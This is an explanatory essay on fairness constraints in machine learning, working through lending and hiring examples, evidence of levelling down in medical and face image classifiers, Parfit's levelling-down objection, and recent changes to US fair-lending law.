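Yang and colleagues show that a similar result holds far beyond the example of ten applicants. If the decision maker uses the best possible rule, and that rule may take group membership into account, a constraint on demographic parity, equal opportunity or predictive equality never lowers the targeted rate for the group where it was lower to begin with. If the rule must ignore group membership, the same constraint can raise both groups' rates or lower both. US law on lending and hiring mostly requires rules that ignore group membership.

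### What the best rule looks like

Hu and Chen found harm with one kind of classifier on one dataset, so the harm could be due to either. Yang and colleagues rule out both explanations by considering a hypothetical decision maker who knows exactly how likely success is for people with any given features, and who picks the rule with the lowest expected loss, known as the Bayes-optimal classifier. No algorithm can do better with the same information, so if adding a fairness constraint leaves a group worse off in this setting, the constraint is the cause.

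Suppose a wrong approval costs *c* and a wrong refusal costs 1 − *c*. The best unconstrained rule then approves anyone whose chance of repaying, *p*, is above *c*. The arithmetic is the same as for the profit-seeking bank's 70% threshold.

Under a fairness constraint, each approval also affects the gap between the groups. Let ν be the amount by which approving a person widens the gap, with a negative value if it narrows the gap. The best rule then approves anyone for whom

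*p* > *c* + λν,

where λ is the price the decision maker puts on a unit of gap. The price is zero if the unconstrained rule already meets the tolerance ε. Otherwise it is just high enough to bring the gap down to ε.

This example illustrates most of what follows. Two groups have 100 applicants each, *c* is 0.5, and applicants come in three types.

| Type | Chance of repaying | Number in A | Number in B |
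|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 30 | 30 |
| Middle | 0.55 | 50 | 20 |
| Low | 0.1 | 20 | 50 |

With no constraint, the bank approves the high and middle types, which gives selection rates of 80% in A and 50% in B.

### Rules that may use group membership

Approving anyone in A widens the gap, and approving anyone in B narrows it. An attribute-aware rule can use group membership, so ν is positive for everyone in A and negative for everyone in B, which raises the threshold for A and lowers it for B. With equal-sized groups and demographic parity, the two thresholds are *c* + 2λ and *c* − 2λ. The signs of ν are the same under equal opportunity and predictive equality. Under equal opportunity, ν is also proportional to *p*, because only people who would repay count towards the true positive rate, and under predictive equality it is proportional to 1 − *p*.

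Theorem 1 follows almost immediately. Lowering group B's threshold keeps everyone in the group whom the bank had already approved and may add others, so B's targeted rate cannot fall. Group A can only lose approvals. As ε decreases, λ rises and the thresholds move further apart, so B's rate never falls.

However, the additional people the bank approves in B are less likely to repay than anyone it had already approved there. B's precision, the share of its approved members who would repay, therefore stays the same or falls (Theorem 2). A's precision, conversely, stays the same or rises. Yang and colleagues find a drop in B's precision concerning because a loan can hurt a borrower who defaults on it, and because extra defaults make the whole group look riskier.

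In the three-type example the bank has a 30-point gap to close. Refusing a middle-type applicant means accepting a 55% chance of a mistake instead of 45%, which adds 0.1 expected mistakes. Approving a low-type applicant adds 0.8. So the bank refuses 30 of A's 50 middle-type applicants and does nothing for B. Both selection rates are now 50%. (The 50 applicants are identical, so a lottery has to pick the 30. Yang and colleagues avoid such ties by assuming that chances vary continuously.)

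This is levelling down, and it is consistent with Theorem 1. Yang and colleagues write that fair machine learning "(weakly) improves" the outcomes of the lower-rate group, and "weakly" includes the case where those outcomes stay the same. Whether B gains depends on whose decisions the bank can change with the least loss. Here those were people in A whom the bank had only just approved. If they had been people in B whom it had only just refused, B would have gained.

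A second population shows this.

| Type | Chance of repaying | Number in A | Number in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 50 | 20 |
| Middle | 0.45 | 20 | 50 |
| Low | 0.1 | 30 | 30 |

Without a parity constraint, the approval rates are 50% for group A and 20% for group B. A rule that can use group membership reaches parity with the smallest loss by also approving 30 of B's middle-type applicants. This raises B's approval rate to 50%, and no one in A loses approval. B's precision falls from 90% to 63%, which is consistent with Theorem 2.

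### Rules that may not

An attribute-blind rule has to treat people with the same features alike, so it cannot penalise membership of A directly. Instead, it raises the threshold for everyone whose features are more common in A than in B, including members of B. Yang and colleagues call these people "advantaged-like" and people with features more common in B "disadvantaged-like". Under demographic parity, ν for a set of features is the share of A that has them minus the share of B that does, divided by the share of the whole population that does.

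In the first example, the middle type is more common in the advantaged group and the low type is more common in the disadvantaged group. The high type is equally common in both, so approving it does not affect the gap in selection rates. A bank that cannot use group membership can reach parity by refusing all 70 middle-type applicants, which adds 7 expected mistakes, or by approving all 70 low-type applicants, which adds 56. It refuses the middle type, and both groups' selection rates fall to 30%.

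Group B has lost 20 of its 50 loans to a constraint that someone may well have imposed to help it. All 20 had gone to B's masked candidates, Yang and colleagues' term for people who look like members of one group but belong to the other. Group A's 20 low-type applicants are also masked candidates, and they would have gained if the bank had chosen the other route.

Equal opportunity and predictive equality also hurt B in this example. These are the selection rates when the bank closes the relevant gap completely at the lowest cost.

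| Constraint | Blind rule (A, B) | Aware rule (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 50% | 80%, 50% |
| Demographic parity | 30%, 30% | 50%, 50% |
| Equal opportunity | 62%, 43% | 72%, 50% |
| Predictive equality | 31%, 32% | 44%, 50% |

In this population, none of the aware rules help B, and all of the blind rules hurt it. The second population reverses the ranking. There the blind bank reaches parity by approving all 70 middle-type applicants, because they are only just below the threshold. Approval rises from 50% to 70% for A and from 20% to 70% for B, compared with 50% for B under the aware rule. A blind bank has to approve or reject everyone of the same type together, so masked candidates get whichever decision for their type costs the bank less.

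### When both groups fall and when both rise

Theorem 3 gives conditions that guarantee each outcome. It uses the ratio (*p* − *c*)/ν, which is the loss per unit of the gap closed by changing a person's decision, for anyone whose decision might change. In the first example, ν is (0.50 − 0.20)/0.35 = 0.857 for the middle type and −0.857 for the low type. The ratio is therefore 0.05/0.857 = 0.058 for the middle type and −0.4/−0.857 = 0.467 for the low type.

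Suppose group A has the higher rate. If every advantaged-like type has a ratio no higher than that of every disadvantaged-like type, the bank closes the gap entirely by refusing people, and neither group's rate can rise. If every disadvantaged-like type has a lower ratio than every advantaged-like type, the bank closes the gap entirely by approving people, and neither group's rate can fall. The first example meets the first condition, since 0.058 is below 0.467, and the second population meets the second.

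Few real lenders will meet either condition. The first can hold only if the unconstrained rule approves nobody who looks like a member of B. If it approves any such type, that type has a negative ratio, because *p* − *c* is positive and ν is negative. The rule must also approve at least one type that looks like a member of A, the higher-rate group, and that type has a positive ratio, so the condition fails. By the same reasoning, the condition for both groups to rise requires that the unconstrained rule already approves everybody who looks like a member of A.

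Both groups can lose even when Theorem 3's condition fails. Under equal opportunity, the high type in the first example is disadvantaged-like, because it contains 27 of B's 43 expected repayers but only 27 of A's 56.5. The bank approves that type, so the condition fails, yet both groups lose loans. For both to lose, it is enough that refusing people is the cheapest way for the bank to close most of the gap.

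When neither condition holds, a group's rate can also switch between rising and falling as the constraint tightens. Yang and colleagues note that this is possible, and it can happen with only four types.

| Chance of repaying | Number in A | Number in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.55 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 20 |

With no constraint, the bank approves 70% of A and 30% of B. At a tolerance of 20 points, its cheapest rule that ignores group membership refuses everyone in the 0.55 type, which lowers approval to 40% of A and 20% of B. At a tolerance of zero, it still refuses that type but approves half of the 0.4 type, and approval is 45% in both groups. A designer who chose 20 points as a compromise would therefore give both groups their lowest approval rate of the three.

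### Where Hu and Chen's result belongs

Hu and Chen's learner applies one boundary to everyone, so their theorem is about the attribute-blind case. In the four-type example, as in the dips they reported, a group loses approvals over one range of ε and gains them over another. The example uses the true gap in selection rates and a bank that knows everyone's chances of repaying exactly, so such dips do not depend on the covariance constraint or on how Hu and Chen counted approvals.

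Theorem 1 and the steady response to ε rule out this harm for an optimal attribute-aware rule. Hu and Chen might still have found it if they had added group membership to their features. The boundary could then have shifted between groups, but a support vector machine with a cap on covariance is not the optimal rule, and Yang and colleagues prove nothing about it.

### Long hair and other proxies

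Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) had already shown in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that rules blind to group membership can harm members of the group they are meant to help. They simulated a company that had always hired on work experience alone. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, so the company hired far more men. The data also recorded hair length, which had no bearing on the job. When the researchers trained a classifier to narrow the gap without using gender, it favoured long hair, so some short-haired women lost offers while some long-haired men gained them.

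*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives a more realistic example, in which a rule for selecting computer scientists cannot use gender. It reaches parity by favouring subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. The rule is meant to promote gender equality, but it marks down a woman who works in machine learning for entering a field with few women.

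Masked candidates become rarer as the features reveal more about group membership. Lipton and colleagues point out that if the features reveal it completely, a flexible enough blind rule can make exactly the same decisions as the aware rule. The blind rule would then give the lower-rate group the same guarantee, but they argue that it should be just as legally suspect. They also warn that a company has an incentive to collect features that predict only group membership, because such features reduce what it must give up to achieve parity.

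They favour openly using separate thresholds for each group. They prove that, for any given pair of selection rates, separate thresholds are at least as accurate as a rule that ignores group membership. Separate thresholds also select the people most likely to succeed within each group, so no short-haired woman loses her place to a less qualified woman with longer hair.

### What the guarantee leaves out

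Theorem 1 compares a constrained aware rule with an unconstrained aware rule, but a bank may currently use a blind model. Suppose that middle-type applicants in the first example repay 65% of the time in A but only 20% of the time in B. A blind bank sees a pooled rate of 52% and approves them all, so the selection rates are 80% in A and 50% in B. If the bank could see the groups, it would refuse B's middle type, which would lower B's rate to 30%. If it then had to equalize selection rates, its cheapest option would be to refuse A's middle type too, leaving both groups at 30%. Theorem 1 holds, because B's rate is no lower than under the unconstrained aware rule. But B receives 20 fewer loans than under the blind model, so it has good reason to prefer that model.

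The theorem is also about optimal rules. Yang and colleagues note that standard learning methods approach the optimum as the sample grows. A large lender is therefore more likely to get close to it than a hospital with a few hundred patients in the smaller group. They also assume that the decision maker can approve any number of people, whereas a university or a job programme often has a fixed number of places.

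The guarantee also does not always go to the historically disadvantaged group. If that group has the higher false positive rate and approval is the favourable decision, an aware rule under predictive equality can only take approvals away from it.

### Equal precision

The guarantee from Yang and colleagues covers three metrics but does not extend to some others, such as equal precision. Equal precision requires that the people a rule selects be equally likely to be qualified in each group, so an approved borrower in B must be as likely to repay as an approved borrower in A. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, relied partly on this metric to defend the tool against the charge of racial bias.

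*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) derives the best rule that uses group membership under this constraint. The precision the bank sets for both groups determines its average profit per loan. If that average is positive, the bank maximizes its profit by making as many loans as it can while keeping each group's precision exactly at that level.

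If the target is above a group's base rate, the bank uses an ordinary threshold, starting with the best applicants and working down until the average chance of repayment falls to the target. If the target is below the base rate, even lending to the whole group would leave the average too high, so the bank has to refuse some of the best applicants. The cheapest way to do this is to start with the worst applicants and work up until the average reaches the target, which means refusing the people most likely to repay.

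In one of their simulations, the bank earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so without a fairness constraint it would lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.3. The base rate of repayment is 60% in the smaller group and about 40% in the larger one, which is ten times the size. The most profitable rule under equal precision lends to everyone in the smaller group whose chance of repaying is below 0.84 and to nobody above it. The bank loses less profit by turning away the smaller group's best customers than it would by raising the larger group's threshold further.

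When the two groups are the same size, the rule looks more normal, but the group with the lower base rate does worse. Its precision under a common threshold is 51%, against 63% for the other group, so the bank has to raise that group's threshold from 0.30 to 0.44, while the other group's falls to 0.08. The distributions in the simulation imply that the lower-base-rate group's selection rate drops from about 65% to 41%, and that the other group's rises from 92% to nearly 100%. Baumann and colleagues expect this pattern to be common, because a single threshold usually gives the group with the lower base rate a lower precision. Theorem 2 is consistent with this. The three metrics that Yang and colleagues study help that group, when they help it at all, by letting its precision fall, which equal precision may forbid.

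In their test on the COMPAS data, the people a rule selects go to jail. In one version, releasing someone who reoffends counts as ten times worse than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. The unconstrained rule detains everyone whose estimated risk is above 15%. Requiring equal precision raises the threshold to 27% for white defendants and lowers it to 5% for everyone else, so the rule detains almost all non-white defendants.

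### What US law allows

A lender in the United States is not free to choose the aware rule. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), provides that a creditor "shall not consider race, color, religion, national origin, or sex" in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law permits or requires it. This wording is from the edition published by govinfo (2017), and the 2026 changes kept the general ban. Setting a threshold based on an applicant's race plainly counts as considering race. Lenders often don't have this information anyway, because the regulation restricts asking for it, with exceptions such as monitoring compliance, as the FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* explains.

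Employers face a similar ban on disparate treatment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment decisions based on race or sex, and a 1991 amendment forbids different cut-off scores for different groups on employment tests. Medicine has more freedom to use group membership, and Yang and colleagues cite clinical decisions as a case where using sex as an input can be justified. In Europe, data protection law restricts even the processing of some attributes, such as ethnicity.

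Until recently, US lenders had an exception for special purpose credit programs, which could reserve loans for groups that had trouble getting credit and define those groups by race or sex. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that bars these programs from using race, colour, national origin or sex as criteria, according to the bureau's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, reads the change as applying only to for-profit lenders. In August, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programs, as Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

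The same CFPB rule weakened a main legal reason for lenders to care about group gaps. Under disparate-impact liability, a neutral-looking practice that harmed a protected group more than others could be illegal, unless it met a business need that a less harmful alternative could not meet as well. The CFPB removed this test from Regulation B and declared that ECOA does not recognise it. The change took effect on July 21, 2026. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

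The disparate impact test still applies under some other laws. NCLC points out that the Supreme Court upheld it in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and that state laws in places such as New York and California may apply it to other loans. The test may also return to ECOA, because a fair housing group has sued in Washington to overturn the CFPB's rule. Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second suit on October 29. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the statute (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

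The disparate-impact test is more secure in hiring, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and no agency can remove it. Agencies can decline to enforce it, though, and in 2025 President Trump ordered them to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws that include disparate-impact liability, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). Rejected applicants can still sue employers on their own.

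Lenders who train a blind model to meet a fairness constraint may also violate the amended Regulation B. It still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies for protected traits if someone "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on those traits. A model that lowers scores for features typical of advantaged applicants in order to close a racial gap arguably fits that description, even though it doesn't take race as an input.

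## Equality reached by making people worse off

A bank that knows everyone's chances of repaying can still meet a fairness constraint by refusing people in both groups. A trained model, which works from far less information, can also reach equality by making more errors. If a model misses 10% of tumours in one group of patients and 20% in another, raising the first rate to 20% makes the two equal. Studies of image classifiers have found that fairness methods often have this kind of effect. The old philosophical dispute over equality achieved this way applies fairly well here.

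Most of these studies measure how well off a group is by how accurately the model classifies its members. For a diagnosis, this makes more sense than counting favourable decisions, because patients want the right answer. Below, "worse-off group" means the group with less accurate predictions, whether or not it has historically been disadvantaged.

### What happens to each group

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, trained models on two large collections of chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any abnormality, and compared results by race, sex and age. They tested some methods that push a model towards equal error rates across groups and others meant to raise the score of whichever group does worst.

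Three of the parity methods add a penalty during training for differences between the groups' predictions. With the penalty's weight at zero, each is an ordinary model trained on equal numbers from every group. As the researchers raised the weight, the gaps in error rates disappeared, but no group benefited, because any rise in a group's true positive rate came with a fall in its true negative rate. At the weights that achieved parity, the AUC had dropped substantially. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%.) None of the methods that aim to help the worst-off group did better for that group than simply balancing the training data.

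One weakness of this study is that software extracted its labels from radiologists' notes. In an earlier check against radiologists' own labels, the software scored only 54.3 out of 100 on the "no abnormality" category in one of the two collections. Some of the measured loss in accuracy may therefore be lower agreement with incorrect labels.

*Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) tests editing X-rays so that they no longer reveal the patient's age or sex. Across 15 medical findings, the six approaches did not differ significantly in how much AUC varied between subgroups (*p* = 0.32). They did differ in the AUC of the worst-off subgroup, which was lowest with an editor built on an older kind of neural network. With a newer editor, that subgroup's AUC was about the same as with unedited images.

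In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) compared existing fairness methods with normal training of the same networks. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs whose labels include whether the person is male. Averaged over 13 classification tasks, every method lowered accuracy for the worse-off group. Accuracy fell even more for the better-off group, so the gap narrowed. All but one of the methods also lowered true positive rates, even though they improved equal opportunity, a metric that compares true positive rates between groups.

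The researchers' own method, g-SMOTE, blends similar photographs into new synthetic ones for training. With 10,000 real images, it raised the worse-off group's accuracy from 85.68% to 85.91%. But the equal opportunity gap grew from 23.2 to 24.7 points, so anyone choosing by that metric would have rejected a method that slightly helped the worse-off group. In a second experiment, the researchers split people into four groups, by sex and by the correct answer, and kept adding synthetic images for whichever group was doing worst. With 160,000 real images, the lowest group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the equal opportunity gap nearly halved, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

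In the largest comparison, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) ran 13 fairness methods on seven image datasets. For each dataset, they first tuned an ordinary model to do as well as possible for both groups. They then looked through each method's trained versions for one that beat this baseline in both groups on validation images. If there was none, they chose one that helped the worse-off group but hurt the other. They chose one that hurt both groups only if there was no alternative. This procedure favours the fairness methods. One method did not work on one dataset, so there are 90 results on test images.

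| Change from the tuned baseline | All 13 methods | GapReg and MCDP | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups better | 29 | 2 | 7 |
| Worse-off group better, other group worse | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Both groups worse | 39 | 9 | 0 |
| Worse-off group worse, other group better | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | 14 | 7 |

The worse-off group gained in 38 cases and lost in 52. The classification has no "unchanged" category, and many of the differences are a fraction of a point, so some of these gains and losses are surely noise.

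Of the 13 methods, GapReg and MCDP are the closest to an ordinary fairness constraint because they directly penalise gaps between groups. They improved the error-rate parity score in 13 of 14 cases, and the demographic parity score also in 13 of 14. They made predictions more accurate for the worse-off group in only four cases, two of which involved classifying birds. RandAugment helped both groups on every dataset, though it is not a fairness method. It randomly distorts the training images so that the model learns from more varied examples.

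A developer who checks for harm before release may still miss it. The result on test images fell in the same category as the result on validation images in only 49 of the 90 cases.

These experiments are better evidence about how models behave than about anyone's welfare. The CelebA task in Tan and colleagues' benchmark, for example, is to recognise wavy hair, where errors do little harm. There is also less independent support for the finding than the number of papers suggests, because Chris Russell is an author of both the Zietlow paper and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. But the chest X-ray researchers, a separate team, found the same thing on a task that matters.

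### Why it happens

Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that degrading a good result is easier than improving a poor one. Suppose a model is right for 95% of people in group A and 85% in group B, and someone replaces a fifth of its answers with coin flips. A coin flip is right half the time, so accuracy falls to 86% in A and 78% in B. Both groups are worse off, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 8. If coin flips replace every answer, the gap disappears and accuracy is 50% in both groups.

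More generally, replacing a share *q* of the answers with coin flips changes an accuracy of *a* to (1 − *q*)*a* + *q*/2. This multiplies every accuracy gap by 1 − *q*, and the group with the higher initial accuracy loses more. Replacing answers this way requires no information about anyone, so it can close the gap without the new information about B needed to raise B's accuracy to 95%.

Nobody adds coin flips on purpose. Zietlow and colleagues explain why the training of a large network can end up doing something similar. They divide a group's error into three parts. Noise, *N*, comes from cases where the correct label is itself uncertain. Bias, *B*, comes from patterns that the model is too simple to fit. Variance, *V*, comes from having learned from one limited sample when another would have taught the model something different. The gap between the groups' error rates is then

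| (*N*<sub>A</sub> + *B*<sub>A</sub> + *V*<sub>A</sub>) − (*N*<sub>B</sub> + *B*<sub>B</sub> + *V*<sub>B</sub>) |.

In a simple model, such as a linear credit score, most of the error comes from noise and bias, which both appear in the training data. The same decision boundary applies to both groups, and moving it can reduce errors in one group while increasing them in the other. A fairness constraint applied to the training data can therefore work roughly as its designers intended.

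A large image network, by contrast, can classify every training image correctly in both groups, so its bias is close to zero. Most image datasets also give each picture a single label, which leaves no measurable noise. The gap reduces to the difference in variance, |*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>|, and appears only on new images. On the training images both groups' error rates are zero, so any limit on the difference between them is already met and can't improve the network's accuracy on new patients from group B.

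These methods still shrink the gap on new images, and Zietlow and colleagues think they do so by making the model worse. For instance, a penalty may add noise to the training steps, or a method may train the network on synthetic images that don't suit the task. The researchers did not test these possible explanations separately.

This account covers only metrics that a perfect classifier would satisfy. When base rates differ, a perfect classifier violates demographic parity, so that constraint can still change what a network learns from its training data. Nor can the account easily explain every known case. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found losses for all groups on tabular data, where models usually can't fit everyone perfectly. (The guarantee that Yang and colleagues proved for rules that use group membership is no protection here, because it concerns optimal rules and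 doesn't promise anyone more accurate predictions.)

If variance is the problem, more data or more varied data should help, especially for the worse-off group. That would explain why RandAugment has performed well. In Zietlow and colleagues' own tests, RandAugment alone raised the worse-off group's accuracy from 89.15% to 90.17%, about twice the gain from g-SMOTE alone.

### Parfit's objection

Someone could look at all this and reply that equality is worth paying for. The philosopher Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection is an argument against one form of that reply, the view that inequality is bad in itself, apart from any effects it has. O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, quotes Parfit's version, which has four steps:

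1. If inequality is bad in itself, then its disappearance is in one way an improvement, however it comes about.
2. Inequality can disappear because the better-off lose something while nobody gains.
3. A change like that is not an improvement in any way.
4. So inequality is not bad in itself.

The first step only states what "bad in itself" means, and the experiments above give many examples of the second, so egalitarians have to dispute the third. Parfit imagines a world in which some people are blind and others can see. Blinding the sighted would make everyone equal in this respect, but it is hard to believe that this would be good in any way.

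Most egalitarians answer that equality is one value among several, so blinding people would be terrible overall even though it would be better in one respect. O'Neill calls this response definitive. Parfit (2012) thought it missed the point, because a theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse. He found it implausible that equality counts in favour of blinding people at all.

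Larry Temkin, a defender of equality, argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. He traces its appeal to the principle that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. This principle conflicts with the common view that it is in one way bad if the wicked flourish while the good suffer, even if making the wicked suffer too would benefit no one. If that view is right, the third step needs other support.

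Someone who accepts Parfit's objection can still care most about the worst-off. On what he called the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compared the worse-off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone is lower down. A designer who holds this view would look at how well the model serves the worse-off group and ignore the gap between groups. Zietlow and colleagues also recommend, on engineering grounds, that developers judge a model by its error rate in the worst-off group.

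### Strict equality as a default

Mittelstadt and colleagues apply the objection to fairness constraints, but their conclusion is more modest than Parfit's and doesn't require showing that equality has no value. They argue roughly that people adopt these constraints to help disadvantaged groups, that a constraint on the gap can be met by harming people as easily as by helping them, and that making people worse off requires a justification. They find that developers don't do the measurement or reporting that a justification would need. Papers typically report overall accuracy and the size of the gap, so when both fall, the result looks like a fair trade even if every group is worse off. They conclude that strict equality should not be the default and that developers who want it should have to argue for it.

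The reply that equality is one value among several doesn't answer this version, and it counts against the usual practice. A person who weighs equality against other things will give up more accuracy to close a large gap than a small one, and will stop when the loss becomes too great. A fairness constraint doesn't allow for stopping. If the tolerance ε is two points, the best rule that meets the constraint must close the gap to two points, however much this harms the patients. O'Neill dismisses as "one-eyed" the kind of egalitarian who thinks equality should always take priority over other values. A designer who imposes a constraint without checking what it does to each group acts like one, even if the designer's actual views are much more moderate.

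Mittelstadt and colleagues use cancer screening as an example. Suppose a model checks breast scans from two groups, each including 1,000 women with cancer, and detects 900 of the cancers in group A and 800 in group B. The hospital can't quickly improve detection for group B, so it meets an equal opportunity constraint by reducing detection in group A to 800. As a result, 100 more women in group A go home with undetected cancer, with no health benefit to group B.

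Something close to this happened in Tan and colleagues' benchmark, where models had to spot malignant skin lesions in the HAM10000 dataset and patients were grouped as younger or older. MCDP raised the score for error-rate parity from below 90 to 99.5 out of 100, but the AUC for the worse-off age group fell from 84.7% to 80.3%, and overall AUC fell from about 88% to 83%.

### Is the gap itself unfair?

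A woman in group B could reasonably complain about the original screening model. She has as strong a claim to a correct diagnosis as a woman in group A, but the hospital diagnoses women in A correctly more often. On this view, the hospital wrongs her by treating equal claims unequally, regardless of how much anyone receives.

The philosopher Sune Holm has defended parity metrics along these lines, as applications of John Broome's principle of fairness. Castro and Loi reply in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that the principle is about individual people's chances, which are not what parity metrics equalise. Suppose the model finds 80% of cancers in both groups. In group A, every woman with cancer might have an 80% chance of detection. In group B, the model might always find the cancer in four women out of five and never in the fifth, perhaps because she has a type of tissue in which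 it can't detect cancer. The groups are equal on the metric, but the fifth woman has no chance of detection.

Even if group parity captures something about fairness, it can't justify much in the screening case. The woman in group B can complain that the hospital treats her worse than others. Making group A's results worse removes that difference but leaves her with the same 20% risk that the model misses her cancer. Someone who values both equality and lives would refuse to accept a hundred missed cancers just to remove the difference.

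### Equal standing

O'Neill's own defence of equality is a stronger reply to Parfit's objection. He agrees that it would be strange to care about a numerical gap in itself, but he thinks inequality is bad because of how it makes people live together. It can stigmatise the worse-off, damage their self-respect, make them servile, and give others power over them. He imagines a rich society divided by class, with half the people at a welfare level of 100 and half at 150, and a more equal one with everyone at 99. If the first society is full of domination and servility, he thinks the second could be preferable, even though everyone would have less welfare and the richer half would lose about a third of theirs. He admits that this may sound counterintuitive.

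This argument works for some uses of a classifier. Suppose an office installs a door with face recognition that opens at once for 99% of white employees but only 90% of Black employees. The rest wait while a guard checks their badges. If the firm can't improve the system, it might switch it off and have the guard check everybody. On average, both groups now wait longer. But colleagues no longer walk past the same few Black employees standing at the door every morning, and those employees may think that is worth the longer wait.

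If they do, then arguably the Black employees are better off, and this looked like levelling down only because "better off" meant "waits less". O'Neill would go further, since he thinks relations between equals can have value beyond their effect on anyone's welfare. Either way, a measure that counts only accuracy or waiting time leaves out part of what matters to the people concerned.

Cancer screening is different because patients can't see the gap as it happens. O'Neill's argument gives no reason to equalise between populations that never interact. By the same logic, a difference in miss rates that nobody knows about can't humiliate patients, although the missed cancers can still kill them. Once the difference becomes public, women in B may well conclude that the hospital doesn't value their lives as much as A's. Finding fewer of A's cancers would not show that the hospital values B's lives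 any more. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that levelling down can itself do relational harm, including stigma and a loss of solidarity. That seems likely here if patients in A learn why their scans have become less reliable.

### Goods that are worth less when others have more

Some goods lose value as other people get more of them. O'Neill takes the example of high social status from John Rawls. One person can rank high only if others rank lower. A place on a shortlist is similar.

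Suppose groups A and B each have 50 strong candidates for a job. A model identifies 45 of them in A and 30 in B, and the employer picks ten of those 75 at random to interview. On average, four of the ten will be from B. If the model gets worse and identifies only 30 in A, the average for B rises to five. A strong candidate in B then has a 10% chance of an interview, up from 8%, although the model is no better at identifying strong candidates in B.

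As in the screening case, this change lowers accuracy for A and leaves it the same for B. But B gains an interview, so the change isn't levelling down by the definition used here. For this reason, Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that scarce goods can be an exception to their argument.

Missing one woman's cancer doesn't usually help another woman, because her tumour is no easier to treat as a result. The exception is when a hospital finds more cancers than it can treat promptly, since a missed cancer in group A could then free an operating slot for a patient in group B. Even then, the hospital would do better to allocate slots by need, which it could do without making its scans less accurate.

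### Pressure to do better

The last reply is that levelling down is bad, but the threat of it is useful. A developer who can quickly meet a constraint only by making a good product worse has a strong reason to find a better way, such as collecting more data on the group that the model serves badly. This is close to the argument Hardt and colleagues gave for equal opportunity, and Mittelstadt and colleagues allow it as another exception. The remedy is also realistic, since Zietlow and colleagues think large image models need more data.

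The pressure works only if the developer feels the loss and can do something about it. A bank that must turn away good customers in group A loses money every month until it scores group B more accurately, and it can buy or collect better data to do so. A company that sells screening software may hardly notice a few points of accuracy, particularly if the hospitals that buy it look mainly at the fairness score. Meanwhile, the women with undetected cancers are harmed, and they cannot collect the missing scans themselves.

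The argument also depends on the levelling down being temporary. A year of worse lending decisions might be justified if the constraint leads to better data by the end of it, but a year of missed cancers is much harder to defend. A regulator could apply similar pressure by refusing to approve the software until it finds at least 90% of cancers in each group, the kind of minimum rate that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose. That would remove the incentive to make group A's results worse, although patients in both groups would have to go without the software until it was approved.

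## When a favourable decision harms the person who receives it

A loan the borrower can't repay may do more harm than a refusal. This weakens the guarantee that Yang and colleagues proved for rules that may use group membership, because a group can receive more loans and still be worse off if too many of the extra borrowers default. Liu and colleagues worked out when this happens in a model where a bank makes one round of loans and borrowers' credit scores then rise or fall.

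### The outcome curve

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" (Liu et al., 2018) simulates lending in which a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. For someone with a chance *p* of repaying, the expected change is 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*), or 225*p* − 150. A loan therefore raises the borrower's expected score only if *p* is above two-thirds.

Suppose group B has 100 applicants. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, and a loan raises their scores by an average of 52.5 points. Thirty have a 70% chance, and a loan raises their scores by an average of 7.5 points. The other 50 have a 50% chance, and a loan lowers their scores by an average of 37.5 points. The bank approves the safest applicants first.

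| Approved in B | Expected to repay | Expected to default | Change in B's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 | +10.5 |
| 50 | 39 | 11 | +12.75 |
| 70 | 49 | 21 | +5.25 |
| 100 | 64 | 36 | −6 |

Liu and colleagues use the term "outcome curve" for the graph of the last column against the selection rate. Each new borrower is no safer than the one before, so the curve rises, flattens and then falls. In this example, it peaks at a selection rate of 50%. After that, each extra percentage point of approvals lowers the mean by 0.375 points, and the curve crosses zero at 84%.

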